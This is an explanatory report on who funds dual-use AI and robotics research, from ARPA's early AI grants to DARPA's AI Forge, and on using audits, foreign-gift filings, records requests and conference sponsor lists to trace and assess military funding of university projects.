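# Who pays for dual-use AI and robotics research, what it really costs, and how to scrutinise it early

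## What dual-use research is and who pays for it

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both civilian purposes and military or harmful ones. Much work in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics is dual-use. Software that lets a drone navigate by camera can guide it through a collapsed building or towards a target, and most of the code is the same for both. Governments, armed forces, companies and foundations all pay for such work, sometimes in the same laboratory in the same year.

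### Two senses of the term

Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term "dual-use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. The term now has two meanings. In arms control and export control, it commonly means technology with both civilian and military uses. Export control is the law that requires a licence before listed goods, software or know-how go to certain countries, users or uses. In wider debates, "dual-use" often covers anything with a good or harmless purpose that somebody could also use for a harmful purpose its developers did not intend, military or not.

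The two senses cover different projects. A robot that clears landmines for soldiers and farmers is dual-use in the narrow sense, though few people would call either use harmful. Righetti and Boulanin point out that military use is not the same as misuse. A program that restores lost voices, but that a scammer can use to impersonate someone's daughter, is dual-use in the broad sense even if no army wants it. A researcher asked whether such a project is dual-use may therefore truthfully answer "no" on an export form and "yes" on an ethics form.

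Most dual-use research becomes dual-use by accident. The makers of ROS, an open software ecosystem for robots, intended it for civilian purposes, but a version named ROS-M now supports military robots. Ukrainian manufacturers build kamikaze drones with Betaflight, open-source flight-control software for multi-rotor aircraft. When research is dual-use by design, its planners consider and enable both civilian and military applications from the start.

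### How close the work is to use

Funders classify research by how close it is to an application. Basic research is done without a specific application in mind, while applied research aims at one. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, budgets basic research as category 6.1 and applied research as 6.2. These are the first two of eight categories, and the later ones cover prototypes and systems already in service.

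Basic and applied research get a small share of the department's research and development budget. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) cites 2022 figures from the Congressional Research Service in which the department accounts for 41.2 per cent of all federal research and development money. Less than a tenth of the department's share went to basic and applied research together, and basic research got about a third as much as applied. Basic research therefore received under 2.5 per cent of the department's research and development budget, but it is the part that a university ethics committee is most likely to see.

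The label "basic research" matters because many academics will take military money for basic research but refuse it for weapons work, and because export rules exempt much basic research. Widder and colleagues, who read Pentagon grant calls from 2007 to 2023, dispute that the distinction between basic research and weapons work separates any research from battlefield use.

The technology readiness level (TRL) is a finer measure. NASA devised the nine-step scale in the 1970s, and the Pentagon and the European Union later adopted it. The table follows an invented but ordinary project through all nine steps. The project is a drone that steers by camera where satellite navigation does not work.

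| TRL | Meaning | The camera-guided drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Researchers work out how the shift between two images reveals the camera's own movement |
| 2 | Technology concept | They propose to steer a drone this way underground |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Their program recovers the right flight path from recorded video |
| 4 | Validation in the laboratory | A drone flies a course indoors while fixed cameras check its position |
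| 5 | Validation in a relevant environment | The drone copes with dust and poor light in a mock tunnel |
| 6 | Demonstration in a relevant environment | A full prototype maps a disused mine |
| 7 | Prototype in the operational environment | The prototype inspects a working mine during a shift |
| 8 | Complete and qualified system | The finished product passes its safety certification |
| 9 | Proven use | Mining companies fly it every day |

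Basic research sits roughly at levels 1 and 2 and applied research at levels 3 to 5, though agencies draw the boundaries differently.

The more mature a piece of research is, the less work remains for someone who wants to misuse it. Righetti and Boulanin point out that a theoretical paper takes far more effort to misuse than a finished software package. Documentation also matters, because even an expert may struggle to reuse code that nobody has tested or explained.

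But a TRL measures progress towards one particular use, so it can mislead when the same technology has another. A team that wants the drone to keep flying when an enemy jams satellite signals can start with the code already tested at level 4 or 5. A project that looks years away from a product in a mine may therefore be much closer to a weapon. Righetti and Boulanin think the remaining work is shrinking as robotics moves to large general-purpose models, which work across many robot bodies and sensors and need less engineering to adapt.

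### Who has paid

The first funding for AI as a field was private and small. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, and companies paid for their own people to attend. But the US Air Force paid for almost all of Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program from the same year that many regard as the first successful AI program.

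The US government founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. In 1962 this military agency, later renamed DARPA with the "D" for "Defense", opened an office for computing. It supplied most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s.

For the first ten to fifteen years, the funding terms were loose. Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the ARPA office, justified AI to the agency as a key to military command and control, but the researchers he funded saw the same work as more or less free of immediate applications.

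In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Managers now had to defend AI projects by their immediate value to the armed forces. The change affected work on Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Its builders had set out to make automatons that could gather information in a hostile environment, and in the process they did lasting basic work on planning and machine vision. The National Research Council records that the institute was still heavily criticised because the funder's expectations had changed.

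DARPA's largest investment of the period was the Strategic Computing Initiative. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the agency spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on chips, computer architecture and AI software in pursuit of machine intelligence. It did not reach that goal, though it had technical successes. The planned products were military. *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. Yet Roland and Shiman found that DARPA cared little whether a technology was civilian or military, and argued strictly from national security when Congress or the armed services forced it to. An old budget justification may therefore not accurately describe what the researchers were doing.

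DARPA commissioned the book and paid the two historians through a Navy centre, a contractor and Duke University. The agency then withdrew because its new office director reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that enemies would use an unfavourable one. Duke and Roland covered the shortfall, which makes the book easier to trust than an official history, although the historians never got full access to the agency's files.

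Research funded by the military can end up in civilian products. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to speech recognition, then ended the programme amid a quarrel over how to score the tests. The programme's work at Carnegie Mellon University led to Dragon Systems' dictation software, which office workers were buying by 1997. The robotics software ROS and the drone firmware Betaflight moved from civilian to military use.

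Company money became much more important in AI research after 2012, when a University of Toronto team won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. Google hired the team the next year and bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Companies have since built the largest AI systems because they can afford the computing. The Pentagon has also kept funding AI research. It asked for $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing for 2024, Widder and colleagues note, and Carnegie Mellon, one of ARPA's first AI centres, still got 42 per cent of its research funding from the department.

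The European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, Horizon Europe, pays only for work with a civilian focus, while a separate European Defence Fund pays for military research. The European Commission has proposed loosening this separation from 2028 to allow projects that are dual-use by design.

In the United States, military and civilian research money is already mixing. On 1 June 2026 DARPA announced AI Forge, a joint programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian body. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) and NSF's parallel announcement describe 15 research challenges in three areas: interpretability (making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people), control (gathering evidence that a system stays within bounds, and finding ways for people to keep charge of more capable ones) and adversarial robustness (keeping a system working under deliberate attack). DARPA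 has a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027, about 17 per cent more.

The agencies settled the list with AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence bodies. They argue for public money on the grounds that industry neglects many problems important to national security because they have no immediate commercial application. That argument is only partly convincing here, since the leading AI companies do research in all three areas. The agencies also expect industry to adopt the results, so AI Forge meets the definition of dual-use by design, though neither announcement uses the phrase. For example, a doctoral student who works out why a model makes a certain mistake could be helping both a hospital and a military targeting cell.

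The sums are modest. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year. A Department of War release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States* puts the programme at $40 million. If all of that went to projects receiving between $750,000 and $3 million each, it would fund about 13 to 53 of them.

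How the money reaches researchers deserves more attention than the amount. A forum of universities, companies and government representatives will choose, fund and manage the projects, and a nonprofit will administer the forum. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses from universities. The forum's own site, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, lists 129 participating institutions and no active projects yet, and says Riverside Research posts the calls for proposals. This kind of arrangement can produce pass-through funding, which reaches a research group through an intermediary, so the group's records may name only the intermediary.

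### Why the checks come early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston in Birmingham described a difficulty that anyone examining research before deployment will face. To avoid the harm a technology does, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must still be able to change it. These two conditions are rarely met at the same time. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow (quoted in Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma*, 2016).

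When the camera-guided drone is at level 2, a funder can redirect the project with a paragraph in the grant agreement, but nobody can say whether the work will be used in mining or in munitions. At level 9 its use is clear, but customers already depend on the product, and if the team published its code, there are copies on machines the team doesn't know about. Betaflight's developers, for example, have no practical way to stop drone factories from using their software.

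Even at level 2, a funder or a committee can find out who is paying, on what terms, and what the system already does in the laboratory. These facts are worth collecting first, and none of them requires a forecast. Dragon's dictation software began with military money and ROS began with civilian aims, so the source of funding is a poor guide to eventual use. It is a better guide to which questions the group had to promise to answer and who is expecting the results. The system's current abilities indicate what an outsider could do with the work right away.

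Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma more often than they examine it. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), by Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt, identifies three assumptions behind it, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act, and questions whether they still hold now that science, technology and industry are so entangled. The doubt about timing has some force in AI. A company can train a model and have its own staff using it within weeks, which leaves very little time to ask questions early.

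Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised people to prefer choices that they could reverse and that would do little harm if they proved wrong. For a funder, that might mean paying in instalments, with a review before each one. A laboratory could at first withhold the parts of its code that it could not recall once released.

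## Finding out who paid for a project

No single record reliably names everyone who paid for a research project, so a search has to cover several. It saves time to check them in order of effort: the paper's acknowledgements, grant databases, university audit schedules, filings about foreign money, freedom-of-information requests, and lists of companies that sponsor laboratories and conferences. The acknowledgements take a minute to read, but a freedom-of-information request can take months.

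Two investigations from 2026 are a good test of these records because the reporters needed nearly all of them. *Documents Reveal Trail of Unreported Millions From Israeli Military to U.S. Universities* (Hussain 2026, Drop Site News) reports that Israel's Ministry of Defense and Israeli arms companies put millions of unreported dollars into weapons research at US universities. *Scientists at 30 US schools have done military research for Israel*, from Responsible Statecraft, counts at least 70 projects for the ministry at 30 or more US universities since 2009. Both articles criticise the funding, but their main evidence is documents that others can obtain and check.

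These cases also show that "who paid?" can have two answers, and anyone judging such a project needs both. The US government was often the funding origin (the body whose money ultimately pays), because much of the ministry's money began as US military aid, but the ministry decided what to buy.

### The paper and the grant databases

Journals usually ask authors to name their funders in a short statement near the end of the paper. The grant number is the most useful part, because readers can use it to find the award record, which normally gives the amount, the dates and a summary that the researchers wrote before they had results. The personal thanks can also be informative. A University of Michigan engineer studied fleets of delivery drones with money from the Israeli ministry, and the published paper mentions only civilian uses such as carrying medical supplies. But the engineer thanked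 the chief technology officer for multi-domain warfare at Rafael, an Israeli arms company, for help with the method, according to Responsible Statecraft.

If a paper has no funding statement, the work may have had no outside money, or the authors may have left the funder out. In 2015 two researchers, one in Chicago and one in Israel, told the ministry they wanted to understand how to detect buried explosives, which they called a major battlefield challenge. A public paper on nearly identical experiments listed civilian applications such as mining and named no funder. Neither researcher answered the reporters' request for comment.

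It can also be hard to match a grant to a paper. The ministry gave one computer-vision researcher $120,000 to work on software that describes video in words, and the researcher's group later presented object-detection software at a conference in Tel Aviv. Halgren and Rewegan report in *US Universities Rake in Millions Doing Israeli Military Research*, a reprint of the Responsible Statecraft article with added replies, that the researcher said the conference paper had nothing to do with the ministry's money. The researcher did not say which papers did. A grant and a paper on related subjects by the same person are therefore a lead to follow up, but they prove little without a document connecting them.

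Public grant databases work well for ordinary government grants. USAspending.gov covers US federal awards, and CORDIS covers projects under the European Union's research programmes. Both name the recipient and the programme. Neither shows a company's gift to a laboratory or a foreign ministry's purchase of research.

Some universities keep databases that include such money, but they can withdraw them. AURDIP's *MIT Shuts Down Internal Grant Database*, a repost of a news report, says that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) closed its database after people had used it to trace Israeli military funding, including money for a project on swarms of autonomous robots. MIT puts its ministry-linked projects at $4 million for fiscal years 2015 to 2024, plus $290,000 in 2025. Student protesters alleged more than $11 million over about a decade, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.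 With the database closed, outsiders cannot easily tell which figure is right. It is prudent to save a copy of any record on the day one finds it.

### University audit schedules

US universities that spend large amounts of federal money must have that spending audited every year. The audit includes a schedule of expenditures of federal awards. The State of Connecticut's *Schedule of Federal Awards (SEFA) Instructions for FYE June 30, 2024* (2023) describes this schedule as a list of all federal awards that supplements the financial statements. A typical line gives the federal agency, the programme and the amount spent that year. If the money came through another body, the line should also name that body. The Federal Audit Clearinghouse, a government website, publishes most of these audits.

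This makes the schedules the best public record of pass-through funding. Columbia University's audit for fiscal 2024 lists $25,327 for work on tiny resonating sensors under the US Department of Defense. The Israeli Ministry of Defense appears only in the column for the pass-through name, so a reader who checked only the agency column would take the entry for an ordinary Pentagon grant.

The ministry appears in an American audit because its purchasing office in the United States spends roughly $3.3 billion a year of the military aid that Israel receives under a US programme called Foreign Military Financing. Most of that goes on weapons and equipment, but the office also buys research from universities under the heading of "defense articles and services". The University of California, Irvine, for example, had to certify that it was agreeing to sell defence articles to a foreign government.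 MIT has said that the money for its ministry projects originated with the Pentagon. That may not be true everywhere, since Hussain found no public document that shows whether the money came entirely from US aid, entirely from Israel's treasury or from both.

Few other records would reveal these purchases. The government classes them as direct commercial contracts, and those for Israel require notice to Congress only if they exceed $100 million. For more than 35 years, Israel was one of ten countries that could spend US aid through such contracts. In April 2026 the Pentagon extended the arrangement to more than 50 countries, according to Responsible Statecraft. Other defence ministries may therefore begin to appear in the pass-through column.

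Audit schedules cover only federal money, so they omit private gifts and contracts that foreign companies pay for from their own funds. They record what a university spent in one year, not the total the sponsor promised. Columbia's $25,327, for example, belongs to a project that received $329,191 between 2021 and 2024, but finding that total requires adding up several audits. Some states also audit all their public bodies together. Florida's statewide audits show $1,195,795 passing through the Israeli ministry from 2012 to 2021 but don't name every university that received a share.

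### Foreign-gift filings

Money that never passes through the federal budget may still appear in filings under Section 117 of the Higher Education Act, which requires US universities that receive federal assistance to report foreign gifts and contracts once those from a single source total $250,000 in a calendar year. Reports are due by 31 January and 31 July. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education*, makes them public records.

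On paper, the duty to report foreign gifts and contracts is broad. A foreign source can be a government, a company, a person who is not a US citizen or national, or an agent of any of these. Bureau (2024), in *Foreign Gift and Contract Reporting*, told college administrators on behalf of the Education Department that subcontracts count. In-kind support such as equipment or materials also counts, normally at its market value.

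Universities must also report foreign money that reaches them through an intermediary. In one example from the U.S. Department of Education's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an alumni association passes on $300,000 from a foreign donor. A university that checks only the association's name has not checked adequately and should have reported the gift. The same applies to a contract with a Delaware foundation that takes orders from an organisation in Qatar.

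Even so, a great deal of money stays out of the public filings or appears in them with little detail:

- Universities do not have to report anything below the threshold, and they do not file a statement that they had nothing to report. An empty search result may mean that there was no money, that there was less than $250,000, or that the university failed to file.
- For private foreign donors, the law asks only for the total from each country. It does not ask for names.
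- A university must describe the conditions on a gift or contract only if they concern faculty appointments, the creation of departments, research programmes or posts, the admission of students, or aid reserved for particular groups of students. A sponsor's right to review papers before publication is not on the list. An unrestricted gift needs no description.
- The US subsidiary of a foreign company counts as a foreign source only if it acts for its parent. A US subsidiary of Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, paid the University of Tennessee $514,500 between 2023 and 2025. The records that Hussain cites describe this only as tuition for various students.
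- Some money has no traceable donor. If many people give to a trust and let its trustees decide how to spend the money, the university needs to ask only whether the trust itself is foreign.

Filings can also overstate what a university received. Universities report a contract's full expected value when they sign it. COGR, an association of research universities, has pointed out that multi-year contracts for clinical trials may end early.

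The age of a filing also matters, because a search that finds nothing for a year such as 2012 is weak evidence that a university received no foreign money. Congress passed Section 117 in 1986, but universities and the Education Department largely ignored it until 2018, when the director of the FBI told senators that China was exploiting the openness of American research. Higher Ed Dive's *What does Trump's executive order on foreign gift reporting mean for colleges?* reports that the department opened investigations into several prominent universities between 2019 and 2021. By the administration's count, these led universities to disclose $6.5 billion that they had not reported before.

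In early 2026 the department opened a public dashboard for the filings. Universities reported more than $5.2 billion for 2025, in about 8,300 transactions averaging roughly $630,000 each. But the dashboard's headline figure in May was $72 billion from 194 countries. Higher Ed Dive's *A new site tracks foreign gifts to colleges. Is it misleading?* quotes Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, a universities' association, who objects that the dashboard adds up many years but appears to cover only one, and that it omits what the money was for. The department replied that the data go back to 1986, that the vast majority was disclosed since 2019, and that a university embarrassed by its foreign funding should look harder at the sources.

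The department's reply does not answer the objection, because someone who sees $630 million from China beside Harvard's name still cannot tell from the dashboard how many years the total covers or which laboratories, if any, received the money. National Law Review's *Federal Government Launches New Section 117 Foreign Gift and Contract Reporting Portal* (2026) reports that the site still offers the older data files for download. Those files are a better starting point for matching a payment to a project.

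### The fight over donors' names

Since about 2020 the Education Department has required universities to give it the names and addresses of their large foreign funders. The American Council on Education feared that publication would expose some donors to religious or other persecution, and the department promised to keep the names confidential. As late as December 2024, Bureau told administrators in slides that the public report would omit the names.

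On 6 July 2026 the department announced that it would publish the names of all foreign sources from earlier filings, where it had previously named only government bodies. Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of Education To Publish Foreign Source Names* reports that the department argued that the public should be able to examine foreign ties to institutions that develop critical technologies with taxpayers' money, and that Section 117 requires publication. The department published 92 names on 15 July and postponed the rest several times before settling on 2 October.

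On 1 October the Association of American Universities, which represents more than 70 research universities, sued. Judge Tanya Chutkan of the federal district court in Washington issued a temporary restraining order the same day. According to PJ Media's *Universities Report Billions From Abroad. Now the Fight Is Over the Names* (2026), the judge thought the universities would probably succeed in arguing that the department had acted arbitrarily by publishing names after six years of written assurances that it would not. The order covered names that the association's members had reported, except the 92 that were already public.

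Chutkan followed this with a preliminary injunction on 13 November, as Townhall's *Judge Blocks Education Department From Releasing Names of Top Foreign Donors* (2026) reports. Quinn (2026), in *The Legal Battle to Reveal Universities’ Foreign Funders*, reported that on 3 December the names were still blocked and the lawsuit was only beginning. In addition to considering the broken promise, the judge had concluded that Section 117 requires universities to report only the totals for each country, not the identities of foreign sources. Pro-Israel groups, worried about money from Qatar and China, have filed briefs in favour of releasing the names.

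The outcome of the dispute matters most for money from foreign companies, foundations and individuals. The law requires universities to identify foreign governments that fund them, so a defence ministry's payments should appear under its country whichever side wins, if they reach the reporting threshold. Universities must keep reporting until the dispute is resolved.

### A worked example from Connecticut

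One of the Drop Site cases shows why the threshold is harder to apply than it looks. In Connecticut's yearly schedules of federal awards, Hussain found $668,456 in spending on a University of Connecticut project called "Impact Point Prediction Research for Short & Medium Range Thrusting Projectiles", spread over nine fiscal years between 2013 and 2023. The schedules list Israel's Ministry of Defense as the funder. Yet the Education Department's latest public data had no entry from Israel for the university.

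Spread over nine years, the money comes to about $74,000 a year, less than a third of the threshold, but whether the university had to report it also depends on whether it was a gift or a contract. A gift counts in the year the university receives it, while a contract counts at its full value in the year the parties sign it, however slowly the money arrives. The Education Department gives the example of a five-year contract at $50,000 a year, which a university must report at once as $250,000.

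The same $668,456 could therefore fall on either side of the line. The arrangements in the table are hypothetical and assume the university had no other gifts or contracts from the ministry in the same calendar year.

| How the money might have come | What counts towards the threshold | Must the university report it? |
|---|---|---|
| One contract, paid over nine years | $668,456 in the year of signing | Yes, once |
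| Three contracts of equal size, signed in different years | About $223,000 in each of those years | No |
| Nine one-year contracts | About $74,000 a year | No |
| Nine yearly gifts | About $74,000 a year | No |

A second ministry project at the university, on magnetic-field sensors, received $251,336 over the same period. A single contract for that sum would have passed the threshold by $1,336. Two smaller contracts from different years might not have passed it, unless one fell in the same year as a contract for the projectile work.

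The gift explanation is unlikely, because the ministry bought its research through contracts. A string of small contracts is plausible, since the video-description project was worth $120,000 and Hussain mentions another contract from 2015 worth $150,000. But NDTV's *Israeli Weapons Firms 'Secretly' Funded Research At 15 US Universities* lists a $600,000 contract at Princeton for a magnetic sensor and $400,000 at Texas Tech University for a high-power microwave system. A single contract of either size must be reported no matter how many years it runs.

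"Unreported" in a headline means that nobody found the money in the federal filings. The university may have had no duty to report it, or it may have broken a law that was hardly enforced before 2018. The Education Department's inspector general was still warning of weak oversight in February 2025, according to Siasat's *Millions in Israeli Defence funding to US universities unreported*. The filings do include a good deal of Israeli money. Dawn gives a total of $375 million from about 100 institutions over two decades, compared with the roughly $15 million that Drop Site found missing or inconsistently recorded. The Connecticut audit doesn't show which explanation is right, because it lists yearly spending but not the dates and values of the contracts, which somebody has to request from the university.

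### Freedom-of-information requests

State law in the United States generally requires public universities to release contracts and correspondence on request. The University of Connecticut publishes a log of the requests it receives, some of which are useful models. In UConn's *FOI #22-300* (2022), a student journalist asked in August 2022 for the university's contracts with Israeli companies, universities and government agencies over the previous six years, with the dollar amounts and related communications. A similar request from March 2026, UConn's *FOI #26-203* (2026), cites the Connecticut rule that an agency must respond within four business days. It may be quicker to ask for what the university released in answer to an earlier request than to start a new search.

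To resolve the puzzle about the threshold, a request would also need to cover each contract's signing date, total value and amendments. It should include the proposal and statement of work, because researchers may describe a project differently to the sponsor than they do in print. Responsible Statecraft drew on more than a thousand pages of such documents. In one, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley told the ministry that a brain-computer interface for fast visual recognition could help detect suspicious activity, a use the published study does not mention.

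A contract can still be read in more than one way. The ministry paid for work by Emilio Frazzoli, a roboticist at MIT, under the title "Rapidly Exploring Random Trees for Missile Guidance". The trees are a standard way for a computer to plan a route, by growing branches at random through the space of possible movements until one reaches the goal. Frazzoli told Halgren and Rewegan that the research concerned a very basic problem, how to move a robot from one point to another, and had nothing specific to do with defence. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but the title shows that the ministry had missile guidance in mind.

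Public-records requests have two main weaknesses. State public-records laws generally do not cover private universities, such as MIT, Columbia and Princeton. The documents behind the count of 70 projects came from just 13 universities, so 70 is a minimum and the true number could be much higher.

Records requests are also slow. Federal agencies answer to a separate law, the Freedom of Information Act, and their first reply is often only an acknowledgement. The Louis D. Brandeis Center, a Jewish civil-rights group, asked the Education Department for its records on universities' foreign funding. JNS's *Brandeis Center sues Trump admin for alleged failure to respond* reports the group's claim that the department postponed its answer six times. A funder or an ethics committee can get the contract much faster by demanding it from the applicant before approving anything.

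### Company and conference sponsorship

When an American company gives money to an American laboratory, none of the records described so far has to show it, because the money is neither federal nor foreign and a private university can keep the agreement to itself. Unrestricted gifts are especially hard to trace, because they pay for the laboratory in general and no particular paper has to mention them. Donated computing can be just as hard to trace. The remaining evidence is whatever the two sides choose to publicise: sponsor pages on laboratory websites, press releases, the employers that authors list on their papers, and logos at conferences.

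Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, used those logos to study the whole field of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. They collected the sponsor lists for 36 of the 42 editions of its three main conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, between 2004 and 2024. They merged duplicates and removed publishers, universities, public bodies and businesses outside technology, which left 469 companies and research institutes.

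They then looked for military or surveillance work on each sponsor's website. If the site advertised none, they searched the web for the sponsor's name together with "military", "defence" or "surveillance". Finally, they compared all the names with six public databases of companies in the arms and surveillance trades, which are different from the government watch lists used in legal screening. A sponsor with both kinds of work counted as military.

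Garcia and Katirai found military or surveillance ties for 44 per cent of the sponsors: 136 did military work (29 per cent) and 70 did surveillance work (15 per cent). Some, such as Lockheed Martin and Anduril, are plainly arms companies. About a third of the sponsors with ties did not advertise the work themselves, so the evidence came only from outside sources. Garcia and Katirai write that these sponsors "hide" it, but their method doesn't support so strong a word, because a company may leave a minor contract off its website without trying to conceal it.

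Unsurprisingly, 83 per cent of the sponsors in face recognition had surveillance ties. Of the companies that collect and label data, 79 per cent also had military or surveillance ties, and a reviewer checking a project could easily overlook the firm that labelled the images.

The 44 per cent figure has several limitations. One author did most of the labelling, and the other reviewed only the sponsors marked as surveillance companies. Both worked mainly from English-language sources, so they probably missed ties elsewhere, which may partly explain why they found more ties among American sponsors than Chinese ones (51 against 41 per cent). Each label covers the whole company, so a conglomerate with one defence contract counts as much as a missile maker. Without a comparison group, the data also can't show whether sponsors have more ties than large technology companies that never sponsor a vision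 conference. Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that their data show a correlation and cannot establish that any sponsorship led to a particular weapon or surveillance system.

Their method is more persuasive when they apply it to a single event. In 2020 ECCV hosted a workshop on fair face recognition, with a contest to build accurate software that showed less bias by gender and skin colour. The contest drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company later renamed Oosto, paid for one prize of €1,000 and two of €500, and its staff labelled the images for the contest's dataset. Israeli authorities were among its main clients, and its systems were in use across the occupied Palestinian territories.

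Face recognition tends to be less accurate on people who are not white, so a company that sells it for watching Palestinians has a commercial reason to want that bias removed. Garcia and Katirai reasonably conclude that even fairness research can serve surveillance, but they do not show that AnyVision put any contestant's method into a product. The sponsorship does show that a surveillance company helped to pay for the contest and prepare its data, and an entrant could have found that out before submitting anything.

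Garcia and Katirai also give a case in which the sponsor's name could mislead in the other direction. NATO has funded research on finding landmines, including a project in which drones film trained honeybees as they gather over traces of explosive. Landmines killed or injured 6,279 people in 2024, 90 per cent of them civilians. The technique could help protect civilians, but it could also help an army clear a path for an attack. NATO's name on the grant fits either use, so a reviewer has to read the grant's description of the work.

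## Judging whether the funder shaped the research

A paper's funding statement shows who paid, but not whether the money changed the work. Suppose a group that builds delivery robots for hospitals wins a Navy grant and then publishes a paper on robot navigation aboard ships. The Navy may have chosen the group because it was already good at steering robots through crowded corridors (selection). The grant may have drawn the group away from hospital work (redirection). Or the group may have done the research it was already planning and added the ship to its proposal to win the grant (relabelling).

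The funding statement looks the same in each case. Other evidence can tell them apart:

| | Before the grant | During the grant | After the money ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The group already works on the funder's problem | It does more of the same | It carries on with less money or another funder |
| Redirection | It works on something else | Its experiments move towards the funder's problem, while similar groups without the grant stay where they were | It often moves again, towards the next funder |
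| Relabelling | It works on something else | Its proposals and reports mention the funder's problem, but its experiments don't change | The funder's language disappears |

Researchers were relabelling their work to suit military funders as early as the 1950s. *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (Rohde, 2026) describes Project Michigan, a large contract for combat surveillance research that the University of Michigan ran at an off-campus laboratory. The university set aside $250,000 of the money, about 5 per cent, for professors whose basic research might apply to surveillance. Psychologists who studied stress and group problem-solving began to describe their experiments in terms of surveillance systems, and philosophers reworked their theories of logic to fit. Defence funders called this "painting projects blue". Rohde treats it as evidence that military money redirects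 research. The philosophers' case supports that, but the psychologists seem mainly to have changed how they described their work.

Joanna Bryson's Air Force grant looks more like a case of the funder selecting research than shaping it. Bryson, an AI researcher, explains in *Why I took military funding* (2016) that the proposal, on cultural variation, grew out of earlier research on the evolution of language. While Bryson was deciding whether to apply, an acquaintance objected that the work might affect where a bomb falls. The acquaintance didn't have that worry about her own work because she studied the evolution of language.

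A funder can also pay for work and not get what it wanted. In *The Lie of "It's Just Math"* (2020), a mathematician recalls trying to interest colleagues on a military-funded project in operads, an abstract way to describe how parts combine into systems. The ideas needed a lot of work before anyone could apply them, and all but one colleague were too busy to think about them.

### Evidence that can separate the explanations

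The easiest test is to compare a group's papers from the few years before a grant with those the grant funded. The experiments matter more than the wording. If the proposal mentions a battlefield but the experiments could have come from the group's previous project, the group has probably relabelled its existing work. The funder has probably changed the work if the group has switched from testing its software on street traffic to testing it on aerial pictures of armoured vehicles.

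But a group's research can also change because its whole field is changing. A computer-vision group that won Pentagon money in 2012 would probably have switched to neural networks over the next few years anyway, because most of its rivals did. A fair test therefore compares funded groups with similar groups that did not get the grant, ideally ones that applied for the same money and narrowly missed it.

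In some fields such groups are scarce. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *Military Funding and Scientific Research* gives old figures from Subrata Ghoshroy, a critic of military research, for the Pentagon's share of research at US universities: 75 per cent in mechanical engineering, 72 per cent in electrical engineering and 30 per cent in mathematics and computer science. If one funder pays for three-quarters of a field, the people working without its money are likely to be unusual in other ways too.

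The comparison also misses people who leave. Bryson took a job in England largely to avoid battlefield robotics, which Bryson says was the only "systems AI" work the United States funded between 2000 and 2002. A study of grant holders would miss this, even though the funding changed who did AI research in America.

Sudden changes in funding are better tests because the researchers did not choose the timing. According to the campaign magazine Science for the People, Pentagon support for basic research fell by nearly half in real terms between its peak in 1965–66 and the mid-1970s, then grew by about 8 per cent a year. If the money was steering research, topics should have shifted as funding fell and shifted again as it recovered. In 2025 the Trump administration ended Minerva, the Pentagon's programme for university social science, so researchers could now check whether its former grant holders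 still study the same questions.

At Michigan, there is still time to collect the "before" evidence. The university and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps maintain US nuclear weapons, plan to build a $1.25 billion computing facility. Los Alamos will get 85 per cent of the floor space. Rohde expects the partnership to shift the university's scientific computing towards weapons questions, but the university has not clearly said how many of its researchers will use the facility or what they will study. Rohde's prediction is based on what happened during the Cold War, so it could be wrong. A list of what Michigan's computing groups are working on today would let someone test it in five years.

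### What Pentagon grant calls ask for

Grant calls are useful evidence because they show what a funder hoped to buy. Widder and colleagues downloaded 46,175 of them from grants.gov, the US government's website for grant opportunities. They kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense and then only the PDFs, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to search the text, find calls that the department reissues each year and sort passages into 40 topics, but their main findings come from reading selected calls closely.

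Several calls for proposals labelled as basic research mention military uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship asks for "blue sky" research and quotes the Defense Department's definition of basic research, which rules out specific applications. But it also requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs, and suggests that studies of neural activity could help connect soldiers to AI agents. An Army call for historically Black colleges mentions artillery targeting as a possible use of laser-based remote sensing. Another call, on the "Internet of Battlefield Things", funds the core work as basic research and offers a route to applied funding.

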